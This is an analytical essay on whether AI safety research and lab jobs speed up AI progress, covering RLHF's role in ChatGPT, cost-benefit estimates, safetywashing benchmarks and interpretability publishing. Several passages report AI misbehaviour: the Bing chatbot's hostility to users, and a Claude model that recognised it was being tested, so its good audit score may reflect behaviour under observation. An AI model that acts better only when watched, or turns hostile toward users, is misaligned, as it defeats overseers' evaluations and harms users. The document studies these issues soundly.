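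The longest defence repeated 307th's argument that warning worried people away from these companies leaves the work to those who worry less. The defender also thought it was good that language models had come before computers were more powerful, because later progress would be slower and leave more time to study each system. The critic asked how that allowed for the money that ChatGPT had brought into chip making. The defender agreed that AI chips were further along as a result, but still expected slower progress overall. The critic's question is a serious problem for the argument, because if an early product also speeds up the hardware, it creates a new overhang while using up the old one.

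The two came close to agreeing about ordinary employees. The defender thought it was fair to say that Anthropic's leaders had significantly sped up AI, but thought a typical employee's effect was very small. The critic told people who had joined Anthropic later that the accusation was probably not about their work, though they should consider whether they were comfortable following their leaders.

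### Joining, refusing and leaving

Two months later, Joe Carlsmith discussed that question publicly in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it studying the risk from AI, and was joining Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its AI model, Claude, should behave. He thought this kind of technology had a double-digit percent chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thought that no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of them, including Anthropic, build it yet.

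He took the job because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. As a first approximation, he wrote, an employee strengthens whatever the institution is doing, good or bad. He guessed that Anthropic did more good than harm, but he did not think his decision depended on it, because he knew people doing valuable safety work at places he considered worse. In a note, he added that parts of the AI safety community had been "overly purist" about safety work that speeds up capabilities, though he saw arguments on both sides.

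He addressed several of the usual worries. He negotiated the freedom to write publicly without approval, except about his own work at Anthropic, and planned to manage his finances so that he could leave. He tried to guard against value drift by staying in contact with people who held other views, but he would not promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, since his colleagues might be right. He admitted that too many safety researchers were already gathering at Anthropic and accepted that he was adding to the problem.

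One reader thought the post amounted to a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and wanted Carlsmith to campaign for an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith had simply weighed the considerations differently. But the first reader correctly pointed out that Carlsmith named the value of his other options as a large part of his uncertainty, then declined to discuss them. It is also hard to generalize from his case to engineers who train models, because his job was to shape how a model behaves.

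Some readers were more interested in whether he would accept shares in the company. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* wanted him to have as few financial ties as possible, because his independence might matter one day. Another pointed out that colleagues might take a warning more seriously if it came from someone who stood to lose money by giving it, but agreed that outsiders would have more trust in someone without shares.

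Wei Dai, whose figures illustrated the argument about economic growth, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans, take part in something he thought increased the risk, or become biased in its favour. Those would be good reasons to refuse even if he were certain that Anthropic would find the money elsewhere and that his refusal would not slow it down.

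Other people have tried to protect their judgement by writing down what would make them quit. The Anthropic employee who defended the company did this before joining, and added conditions as new topics came up. One condition was a severe or wilful violation of Anthropic's safety policy. The employee also promised not to count pay as a reason to stay. But a company can rewrite its policy. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development if it fails to control its models' risks. Another reader asked why a recent rewrite of the policy did not meet the employee's conditions for quitting, and what would. A safer condition would name a specific act, such as releasing a model after a particular test had shown it to be dangerous, so that the company could not change the condition by rewriting its policy.

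### Who replaces the person who refuses

80,000 Hours thinks it is fairly weak to argue, as people often do, that refusing a job makes no difference because somebody else will take it. A company usually offers the job to the candidate it expects to do it best, so the replacement will probably be a little worse. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest companies cannot find enough good people.

How much refusing a job slows an AI company depends on how the company hires. Suppose it has 1,000 equally productive researchers. If it hires everyone who is good enough, each refusal leaves it one researcher short and delays its research by nearly nine hours a year. If it has a fixed number of places and the next candidate is 10 percent less productive, the delay is under an hour. The replacement may also leave a gap at a competitor, which spreads the loss across the industry without making it much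 larger. Either way, a single refusal barely slows the company, and what the person does instead matters more.

A critic quoted under *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* thought the job advice had done harm by giving the most ethically motivated people a "green light" to join AI companies when they might otherwise have accepted low academic pay. This left universities with fewer independent experts who could criticise the companies or advise governments. The loss is hard to measure, but it is at least as plausible as one more engineer speeding up AI, and it is a better reason for some people to refuse these jobs.

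Resigning from an AI job can draw more attention to AI risk than turning it down. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported a surge in public attention to AI risk after Coxon's announcement, though calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies added to it. Few people would have noticed if Coxon had turned the job down three years earlier. But the chance to resign publicly is a poor reason to take such a job, since most resignations get no attention.

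### When AI does part of the research

All these estimates assume that people do the research, which is becoming less true. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, measured how much the company's research organisation used AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. By mid-August, agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that they succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved complex code for running finished models.

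Suppose the company with 1,000 researchers uses agents at OpenAI's August rate. If one researcher leaves and colleagues take over that person's agents, the company loses one workday in 4,100, or about two hours of progress a year. If nobody else can direct the agents, it loses 4.1 workdays in 4,100, or nearly nine hours a year, the same as without agents. Automation therefore reduces the effect of refusing a job when colleagues can take over the agents.

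This calculation treats an agent's day as equal to a person's, which overstates the agents' contribution. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed in the six months to August needed at least one human intervention. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog also objected to measuring the share of work that AI does, because companies with AI choose different work. They may run many experiments that wouldn't have seemed worth a person's time.

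Employees matter more if agents cannot yet do their work. OpenAI's staff still set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks. A research lead who chooses well may now direct far more work than before, while an engineer who watches training runs has become easier to replace. Automation therefore weakens the case for caution for junior employees and strengthens it for senior ones. It also gives junior employees less reason to join, because agents may take over the tasks beginners used to learn from.

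Refusing to work on one dangerous project may achieve even less than these figures suggest. In August OpenAI restricted research on Astra, its most advanced model at the time, for security reasons. The computing power used for one kind of training on models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. If a worried researcher leaves a team, the company could similarly reassign the team's computers to other projects.

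Staff have real power when they act together. In 2023, OpenAI employees threatened to leave and got their chief executive back within days, although they used that power to keep the company going. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that even the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes the industry will slow down. Employees who agree with him have more bargaining power now than they are likely to have in two years, because OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a company that can replace its researchers with software has less reason to fear a walkout.

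The same agents can also do safety research, which strengthens the case for some of the jobs that 80,000 Hours exempts. By October the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. To match this, a nonprofit would have to spend about half a million dollars a year on each researcher, and it still would not have OpenAI's unreleased models. A safety researcher who turns down a job at an AI company for fear of speeding it up by a few hours may be giving up several AI assistants that outside employers can't afford.

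## Did safety research speed up AI? The dispute over human-feedback training

A safety job at an AI company is worth taking only if safety research does more good than harm. People who doubt that it does usually point to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano and other researchers who worried about an AI catastrophe developed RLHF at OpenAI as a step towards controlling more powerful systems. A few years later OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, and investors rushed into AI.

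### How human feedback trains a model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. This gives it a lot of knowledge but doesn't make it an assistant. It may respond to a question with three more, because lists of questions are common on the web.

To fix this, developers show people several of the model's answers to the same request and ask which is best. They use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The standard formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

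P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73 percent. The developers then use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to adjust the original model until its answers score highly. They subtract a penalty from the score if the model moves too far from the original, because otherwise it may produce nonsense that happens to score highly.

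Human-feedback training doesn't require anyone to define a good answer, as long as people can recognise one. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 human judgements.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's own. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 even when InstructGPT was less than a hundredth of the size. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85 percent of the time. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3. It was no better on tests of bias, and it got worse at some standard language tasks until the researchers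 mixed ordinary text prediction back into the training. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning took less than 2 percent of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

For users, then, a cheap procedure helped more than a hundredfold increase in size. But it mostly made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use and added little knowledge.

### The charge that RLHF brought ChatGPT forward

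OpenAI trained ChatGPT in almost the same way and released it in November 2022. Two months later, Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defended his work on the method. Oliver Habryka, who helped run the Berkeley office for AI safety researchers, attacked this defence in the comments.

Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities research, partly because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He also doubted that anyone else would soon have done the same. Among other companies working on capabilities, only Anthropic had set up RLHF, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

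Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because anyone could talk to it on a simple web page, and because the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought that a model trained to imitate good conversations would have caused nearly as much excitement, and that people would have noticed the improvement by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

Both sides had little evidence. OpenAI had trained one model, text-davinci-002, to imitate answers that people rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed only modest differences between the two. Another commenter had found the older model unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better. Neither observation isolates the effect of human feedback, because the older model had also learned from people's ratings and the newer models may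 have differed in other ways.

Habryka had a better argument in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, was hostile to some of its users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that the next best method produced something no company could sell. Others blamed bad training data, since Sydney repeated itself more than some older models that had never had RLHF. One commenter suggested that RLHF helps only modestly with giving good answers and much more with avoiding bad ones. That seems plausible, and it supports Habryka's argument, because a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot will worry most about its worst answers.

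They disagreed less once they put numbers on the speedup. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI was $200 to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano accepted that this was possible and thought it might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had an effect of one to four weeks. Habryka said 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected much of the new money to go to companies aiming directly at AGI and gave some weight to the possibility of a much worse race. Another commenter thought the investment figures were far too high and guessed that the big companies could usefully spend about $50 billion combined in 2023, which would make $10 billion a much larger share.

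RLHF is only partly to blame for those weeks, though Habryka gave it at least half the blame. Christiano later added a footnote guessing that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days. He thought this put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not in the top ten.

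Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about whether someone else would have developed RLHF. Christiano pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3, so Christiano thought he would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have chosen not to work on it if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. As evidence, Habryka wanted to see a company adopt RLHF independently of Christiano's circle. This is a reasonable test, but by 2023 it was too late to run because everyone in the field had seen ChatGPT.

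### What Christiano wanted it for

Christiano never thought RLHF would be enough to control a very powerful system. People can reward good behaviour only if they can recognise it, and a system much cleverer than its judges might do things that only look good. He hoped to move on to methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Like RLHF, these methods needed a model to learn from expensive human judgements, which most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought impractical.

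He argued that safety researchers should solve real problems one at a time, as most fields do. It is hard to interest anyone in how RLHF might fail if nobody has built it. A community that avoided everything useful might avoid engineering altogether and be unable to put its own ideas into practice. He compared holding RLHF back to opposing a better tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would turn people against taxation.

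However, he conceded in the comments that most of the follow-up work had not gone well with GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to work with models about a hundred times smaller than those they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for other people to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. He also thought critics had a stronger case against safety-minded people helping to train large language models at all than against RLHF in particular.

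The benefit seems too small to settle the argument. The work taught people a lot about training models on human judgements, but some of it came years before anyone could use it for its original purpose.

### Christiano's estimate of the side effects

Conjecture, an AI safety company, replied in February 2023 with *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. Conjecture doubted that someone else would soon have had the same ideas. It also argued that people should be especially suspicious of arguments for advancing capabilities, because the work brings money and prestige, and because a single group can go ahead even if everyone else objects.

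Christiano responded with a rough estimate of how much harm safety researchers do by accident, compared with the good they do on purpose. It has three parts:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He put it at 1 to 10 percent.
- B is how much they speed up capabilities by accident, compared with what they would achieve if they worked on capabilities directly. He guessed 10 percent.
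- C is the harm of bringing AI forward by a month, compared with the good of a month's extra safety progress. He used 10, because losing a month also costs everyone else who is preparing for AI.

Suppose A is 10 percent. In a year, safety researchers make a year of safety progress and speed up capabilities by 1 percent of a year (10 percent of 10 percent), or 3.65 days. Each of those days does ten times as much harm as a day of safety progress does good, so the year's work gains 365 days of safety progress and does harm equal to losing 36.5 of them. The harm is A × B × C, or 10 percent of the benefit. If A is 1 percent, the harm is 1 percent of the benefit.

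Christiano had the impression that many people in the safety community thought B was closer to 1, and that some put it nearer 10 for the best alignment work. MIRI's secrecy makes sense on the second view, since a real insight into how minds work could be worth more to an AI company than another year of ordinary engineering. With C still at 10, the harm as a share of the benefit becomes:

| | A = 1% | A = 10% |
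|---|---|---|
| B = 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| B = 1 | 10% | 100% |
| B = 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

Christiano agreed that side effects would be worth thinking about if B were 1, and a major consideration in choosing projects if it were 10. He thought even the top row was too pessimistic, because it was based on the assumption that only capabilities research shortens timelines. Better computers, experience with products and a growing supply of trained people also shorten them. He put research below 30 percent of the total, which lowered his estimate of the harm to about 1 percent.

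He also warned that avoiding risky topics would sacrifice a lot of useful safety work. He guessed that ruling out 30 percent of possible safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting safety work by 30 percent across the board. The first few researchers on a topic usually find the easiest results, and abandoning the topic loses those too.

Suppose safety has ten equally important topics with 100 researchers each, and progress on a topic is proportional to the square root of the number of people working on it. Cutting every team to 70 reduces total progress by about 16 percent. Closing three topics and losing their researchers reduces it by 30 percent. If those researchers move to the other seven topics instead, the loss is again about 16 percent. The loss from closing topics can exceed 30 percent when the topics depend on each other. For example, a way to train honest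 models is much less useful if nobody is working on how to detect a dishonest one.

By these figures, avoiding the risky topics makes sense only if it prevents harm worth more than 16 to 30 percent of the benefit of safety research. If A is 10 percent and C is 10, B must be at least 0.16 to 0.3, which is not far above Christiano's guess. If A is 1 percent, B must be ten times higher, so his conclusion is more secure if safety researchers are a small part of the field.

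B is also an average across safety projects, and RLHF was not typical of them. Most safety papers probably do almost nothing for capabilities, while a few do a great deal. The estimate is a good reason not to worry about safety research in general, but someone whose method is about to make a product much easier to sell should estimate B for that project.

### Whether small accelerations compound

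Conjecture claimed that early boosts to AI progress compound. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, used algebra to answer that claim. He also pointed out that the "small" increase in Conjecture's graph amounted to a third to a half of all the time left, a larger effect than any ordinary paper has.

In his exponential model, a jump worth one month of progress brings every later milestone forward by one month. The same is true of any model in which the speed of progress depends only on how far the field has advanced.

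Conjecture replied with the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment. If that sum grows by 20 percent a year, it will be much larger in ten years. It would be about $12.4 billion, but if all other investment grows at the same rate, the extra money remains the same share of the total and still speeds up AI by the same amount of time.

Small accelerations compound if they raise the rate of progress. If progress became permanently 1 percent faster, a milestone ten years away would arrive about 36 days early, and one twenty years away about 72 days early. ChatGPT may have had an effect like this, because it brought new companies into the race. A commenter from the research group AI Impacts looked for such effects in the history of AI and other technologies and found that large advances did not seem to change the rate of later progress. The work was preliminary, with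 little data and no rigorous statistics.

### Whether faster progress now means slower progress later

Christiano expected most leads to shrink with time because of overhang, meaning ability that people could get from existing hardware or methods but have not yet. If safety researchers had held RLHF back, he reasoned, models would have kept improving while the public underestimated them. Someone would eventually have found the missing technique, and progress would have come in a jump, leaving less time to react.

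In Christiano's example, making AI look a year more advanced today brings AGI forward by only six months, because chips, trained engineers and products take time to develop. The world loses a year now and gets half a year back later, when AI is closer to being dangerous. If a later year is worth twice as much as a present one, the gain cancels the loss. Christiano thought later years were worth much more, since researchers would have more dangerous systems to study and governments would be paying attention. He guessed that most safety work at the time was less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe.

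Even so, he thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3. Conjecture put the change at GPT-2, so their dates differed by only about a year.

Conjecture objected that closing an overhang always means discovering new capabilities, and that nobody knows in advance which of them are safe. Another commenter said that closing one early would clearly be good if someone was almost certain to close it anyway, and if doing so early didn't attract more money or lead to further discoveries. ChatGPT plainly did not meet the second condition.

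Progress has not slowed since. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI ability had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with the change coming in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI models' errors in predicting text, measured before any reinforcement learning, had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022 to 2025. These results don't refute Christiano, because progress might have sped up even more without ChatGPT. But nobody can point to the later slowdown that early progress was supposed to cause.

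Closing one overhang also did not prevent the next. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of these errors, known as pretraining loss. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same pretraining loss. Yet o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability, while GPT-4o scored 127. Two years after ChatGPT's release, more reinforcement learning could still make a similar base model much more capable.

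### Serial and parallel work

Soares gave a different reason to reject small accelerations. He had often heard people defend a project because it advanced alignment more than capabilities, but he thought most such projects did more harm than good. He thought the most important alignment work is serial, meaning each step has to wait for the one before, like the four 25-year projects in his toy model. Capabilities research seemed to him easier to divide among many people.

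His examples came from the history of science. He doubted that a larger team could have produced general relativity much faster, because someone had to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. Sometimes a new generation has to learn a flawed theory before anyone sees what is wrong with it. Work close to the behaviour of current AI systems is easier to divide among researchers, since many people can observe those systems at once.

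One commenter pointed out that nearly all the examples were from theory, and that engineering often speeds up in wartime. Another replied that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, since nobody knew how to do it even in principle. Christiano thought Soares had given no real evidence that the two fields differed in this way. Building AGI may also need serial steps, so a safety project that helps only with the parts many teams can do at once may not bring AGI forward at all.

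Soares believes that C in Christiano's estimate is far above 10. But in his own model, C depends on when AGI would arrive. If AGI is 40 years away, losing two years does no harm, because the 25-year projects still finish. If it is 20 years away, they would have failed anyway. The lost time matters only if it moves AGI from just after the projects would finish to just before.

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so any lost time carries some risk. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 50 years, and safety research needs 25 years. Bringing AGI forward by two years raises the chance of failure from 50 to 54 percent. Bringing it forward by four days, roughly what Christiano thought he had done, raises that chance by about 0.02 percentage points. Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks would raise it by about 0.6 points, which is a lot for one product if failure means extinction.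 Someone who accepts Soares's model should worry a great deal about another product like ChatGPT but much less about an ordinary safety paper.

### How the estimate looks in 2026

The input with the most new evidence is how much research contributes to shortening timelines. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) mainly discussed how companies might agree to slow down, but 机器之心 reports that he also wrote that better algorithms had become the main source of growth in model capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used less than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80 percent of AI progress to factors other than larger training runs and more spending on data.

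These figures look far above Christiano's 30 percent, but they count different things. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

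If better algorithms account for 70 percent of AI progress, and research labour for 55 percent of that, then research labour accounts for about 39 percent of AI progress. AI systems now do part of this labour, so the human share is smaller. Some of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

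Christiano's 30 percent may therefore have been a little low, but this hardly matters. Even if research caused all AI progress, his estimate of the harm would only rise back to the 1 to 10 percent he started with.

C has probably changed more. Christiano expected it to rise as the rest of the world started to prepare for AI, because losing time would then mean losing more useful work. That preparation has begun. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. A company that gives up six weeks of progress for safety must think the time is valuable. If C is now 30, for example, and research labour's share is 39 percent, the harm would be about 1 to 12 percent of the benefit, using Christiano's other figures. With B at 1, it would be 12 to 117 percent.

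B is harder to update, and the evidence here is worse for RLHF. Christiano wrote in 2023 that RLHF did not seem to increase the kinds of ability most relevant to the danger. Since then, reinforcement learning has become one of the main ways to make language models better at mathematics, programming and long tasks. Much of that training relies on automatic checks, such as whether a program runs, instead of people's opinions. But the early RLHF team at OpenAI built a lot of infrastructure for training language models with reinforcement learning, and it would be surprising if none of that experience helped. OpenAI had other experts in reinforcement learning, so the time saved may still have been small.

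Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. METR, an evaluation group, tried to measure how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Concern about helping rivals move faster, whether for safety or for profit, has made it harder to find out how quickly AI progress is accelerating.

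### Measuring side effects project by project

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wants researchers to measure how much each project improves AI's general ability (its "capabilities externality") rather than guess about the whole field, and to choose projects where that effect is small. The rest of the AI industry is already working on general ability, so safety researchers who improve it are mostly doing work that companies would pay for anyway.

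In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including senior author Hendrycks, tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything separate from ability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single ability score for each model, using principal component analysis, which summarises many scores with a few numbers. The ability score captured about 71 percent of the variation between the models. They then checked whether the models that ranked higher on ability also ranked higher on each safety test. A correlation of 100 percent would mean the two rankings were identical.

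| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33% |
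| Calibration error | Knowing how likely an answer is to be right | 20% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other. Several supposed safety tests were therefore as closely tied to ability as ordinary ability tests are. A company could train a larger model and present its higher TruthfulQA score as an advance in safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". The tests of human preference, which are closest to what RLHF aims at, also correlated closely with ability. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, so larger models alone would not fix it.

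The study shows that more capable models tend to score better on benchmarks for the highly correlated problems. It does not show that methods for raising those scores make models more capable, or that research on these problems speeds up AI. For example, researchers studying how to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors may need a hard science exam as a test. Scores on the exam will track ability, but the method of supervision might still be new and useful. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

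Their results are more useful for finding neglected problems. In 2025 Ren and several of the same colleagues published MASK, a test that separates honesty from accuracy by comparing a model's statements under pressure with the beliefs it states without pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Work on honesty in this sense is therefore less likely to duplicate what AI companies get from making models bigger.

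机器之心 reports a newer comparison by Kaplan of four Claude models that had gone through the same later training. More capable models did better in an automated audit for misaligned behaviour. Scores improved from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, where lower is better. Kaplan takes this as early evidence that stronger base models are easier to align. But the most capable model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may be better behaviour under observation.

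Hendrycks's rule works best after someone has run the experiment. A researcher choosing a project has to predict which tests will turn out to be separate from ability, and Ren and colleagues found this hard to do. The rule would probably still have flagged RLHF early, since InstructGPT's main result was that people preferred its answers. Whether researchers should then have stopped depends on how much they expected to learn from RLHF, which a correlation doesn't measure.

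### Whether alignment is the right goal

Christiano thought arguments about side effects often hid a more basic disagreement. He suspected that most people who called a safety project harmful really believed it would not make anyone safer. If they were right, the project would be a waste of effort even if it did not advance AI capabilities.

The physicist Michael Nielsen gives one reason to believe this in *ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal* (2025), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. He worries less about a system escaping human control than about the power that a deep understanding of the world gives to whoever has it. A superintelligence might discover cheap, simple ways to cause enormous destruction, much as physicists discovered that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. A perfectly obedient system would help its user find such methods, and some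 users will want to do harm.

Nielsen also thinks alignment work brings this danger closer. In notes he published in 2023, he compared this work to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so the mechanism that makes them reliable also makes them worth having. Similarly, chatbots that insulted their users would have attracted fewer customers, investors and governments.

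This is a stronger objection to RLHF than Habryka's, because it doesn't depend on how many weeks RLHF saved. It is less convincing as an objection to alignment research as a whole. Nielsen's argument applies best to methods that make a model do what its user wants. A method that makes a model refuse to help with weapons, even when the user is clever and persistent, reduces the danger he describes, although people who can retrain the model may be able to remove the refusals. A method for detecting whether a model is hiding its aims does little to make a product more attractive. And a superintelligence that nobody can control would be dangerous whether or not its users meant well.

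## Whether to publish interpretability research

RLHF made chatbots easier to sell almost as soon as it worked, but interpretability has no such obvious commercial use. Many people who fear AI like interpretability research because looking inside a model might one day reveal whether it is hiding its aims. Even so, some of them began to ask in 2023 whether researchers should stop publishing their findings.

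### How understanding a model could improve it

Shovelain and McKernon began *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* by observing that models nobody understands are harder to use, harder to improve and riskier to rely on. Research that explains them could help with all three.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the steps by which a model reaches its answers. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (April 2023), Hobbhahn and LawrenceC described three ways this research could speed up AI. An attempt to make a model easier to understand might directly make it more capable, though they knew of no case. A finding might give someone else the idea for a better design, and they knew of two papers like that. Better tools might also speed up ordinary development, because an engineer who can see whether a model has learned a concept needs less trial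 and error.

They did not find the short list of cases very reassuring. Tools too weak to improve a model are probably also too weak to make it safe, so the capability gains may arrive together with the safety benefits. Lucius Bushnaq, one of several researchers they quoted, thought alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training. He expected that anyone who could do this would also see how to build much better ones.

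Stephen Casper, another contributor, pointed out that many existing methods make models easier to interpret but worse at their tasks. He also doubted that this kind of research mattered much to engineers, whether they cared about safety or capabilities, because most progress had come from trial and error. But a commenter on Soares's post about interpretability relayed an argument, from a conversation with Habryka and others, that trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, so companies may start looking to research on how models work for ideas.

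### Doing the research without publishing it

A researcher who worries about speeding up AI can still do the work. They can send a private document to a few colleagues, post on LessWrong, put a paper online or submit it to a conference, and each option reaches more people who care about capabilities but not safety. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC wanted researchers to decide how widely to share each project separately, which they called "differential publishing". Fundamental insights into how models work need the most care. Methods for detecting a concept inside a model need less, and another example of a known mechanism needs hardly any. They advised researchers who were unsure to wait and ask someone senior, because publication can't be undone.

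Soares, looking further ahead, predicted in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that the field would stumble on serious capabilities improvements before it learned enough to save anyone, and that by then it would need to work privately. He hoped for a network whose members would promise not to push the frontier, but it would have had trouble including Anthropic, the field's biggest publisher, because Anthropic builds frontier models.

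Casper and Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought that choosing what to work on mattered more than choosing whom to share it with. Nanda wrote that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. Shovelain and McKernon similarly advised choosing safer topics.

People disagree about which topics are safe. One of the field's main problems is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. Nanda thought that understanding superposition was well worth any help it gave to capabilities. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post of September 2023, expected a solution to do more harm than good unless AGI was close, and wanted researchers to study models' values instead. Someone replied that such narrow projects can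 only solve known problems. Researchers can easily choose the safer of two equally useful projects, but superposition is hard to avoid for anyone who wants to understand models in general.

### The Hyena example

Critics of open publication most often cite the case of Hyena, a language model design that researchers at Stanford and in Montreal released in February 2023. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, who signed the statement on extinction risk a few months later.

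Most modern language models are transformers, which rely on an operation called attention. Attention compares every word in a text with every other, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples this computation. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) replaced attention with long filters that blend information from across the text and multiplications that use the text to control what passes through. The computation for this method grows only slightly faster than the text's length.

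Poli and colleagues compared designs before training full models, using small tests drawn from interpretability research. Anthropic's researchers had found "induction heads", parts of a transformer that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it. The tests check for the same skill. In one, the model reads "a, 1, b, e, 3, f, b" and should answer "e", because "e" followed the first "b". An earlier design called H3, or Hungry Hungry Hippos, also drew on Anthropic's work. The case study quotes Hyena's creators acknowledging that their work "would not have been possible without" research on how transformers work inside.

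Hyena could still do the recall exercise with 97 percent accuracy on sequences of 131,000 items. On texts of about 64,000 tokens (word fragments), it ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention. With 355 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, it predicted ordinary text about as well as a transformer and needed almost a fifth less computation to train. But at a smaller size it saved almost no computation, and on short texts it was slower than optimised attention. Poli and colleagues did not test any language model with more than a billion parameters in that paper.

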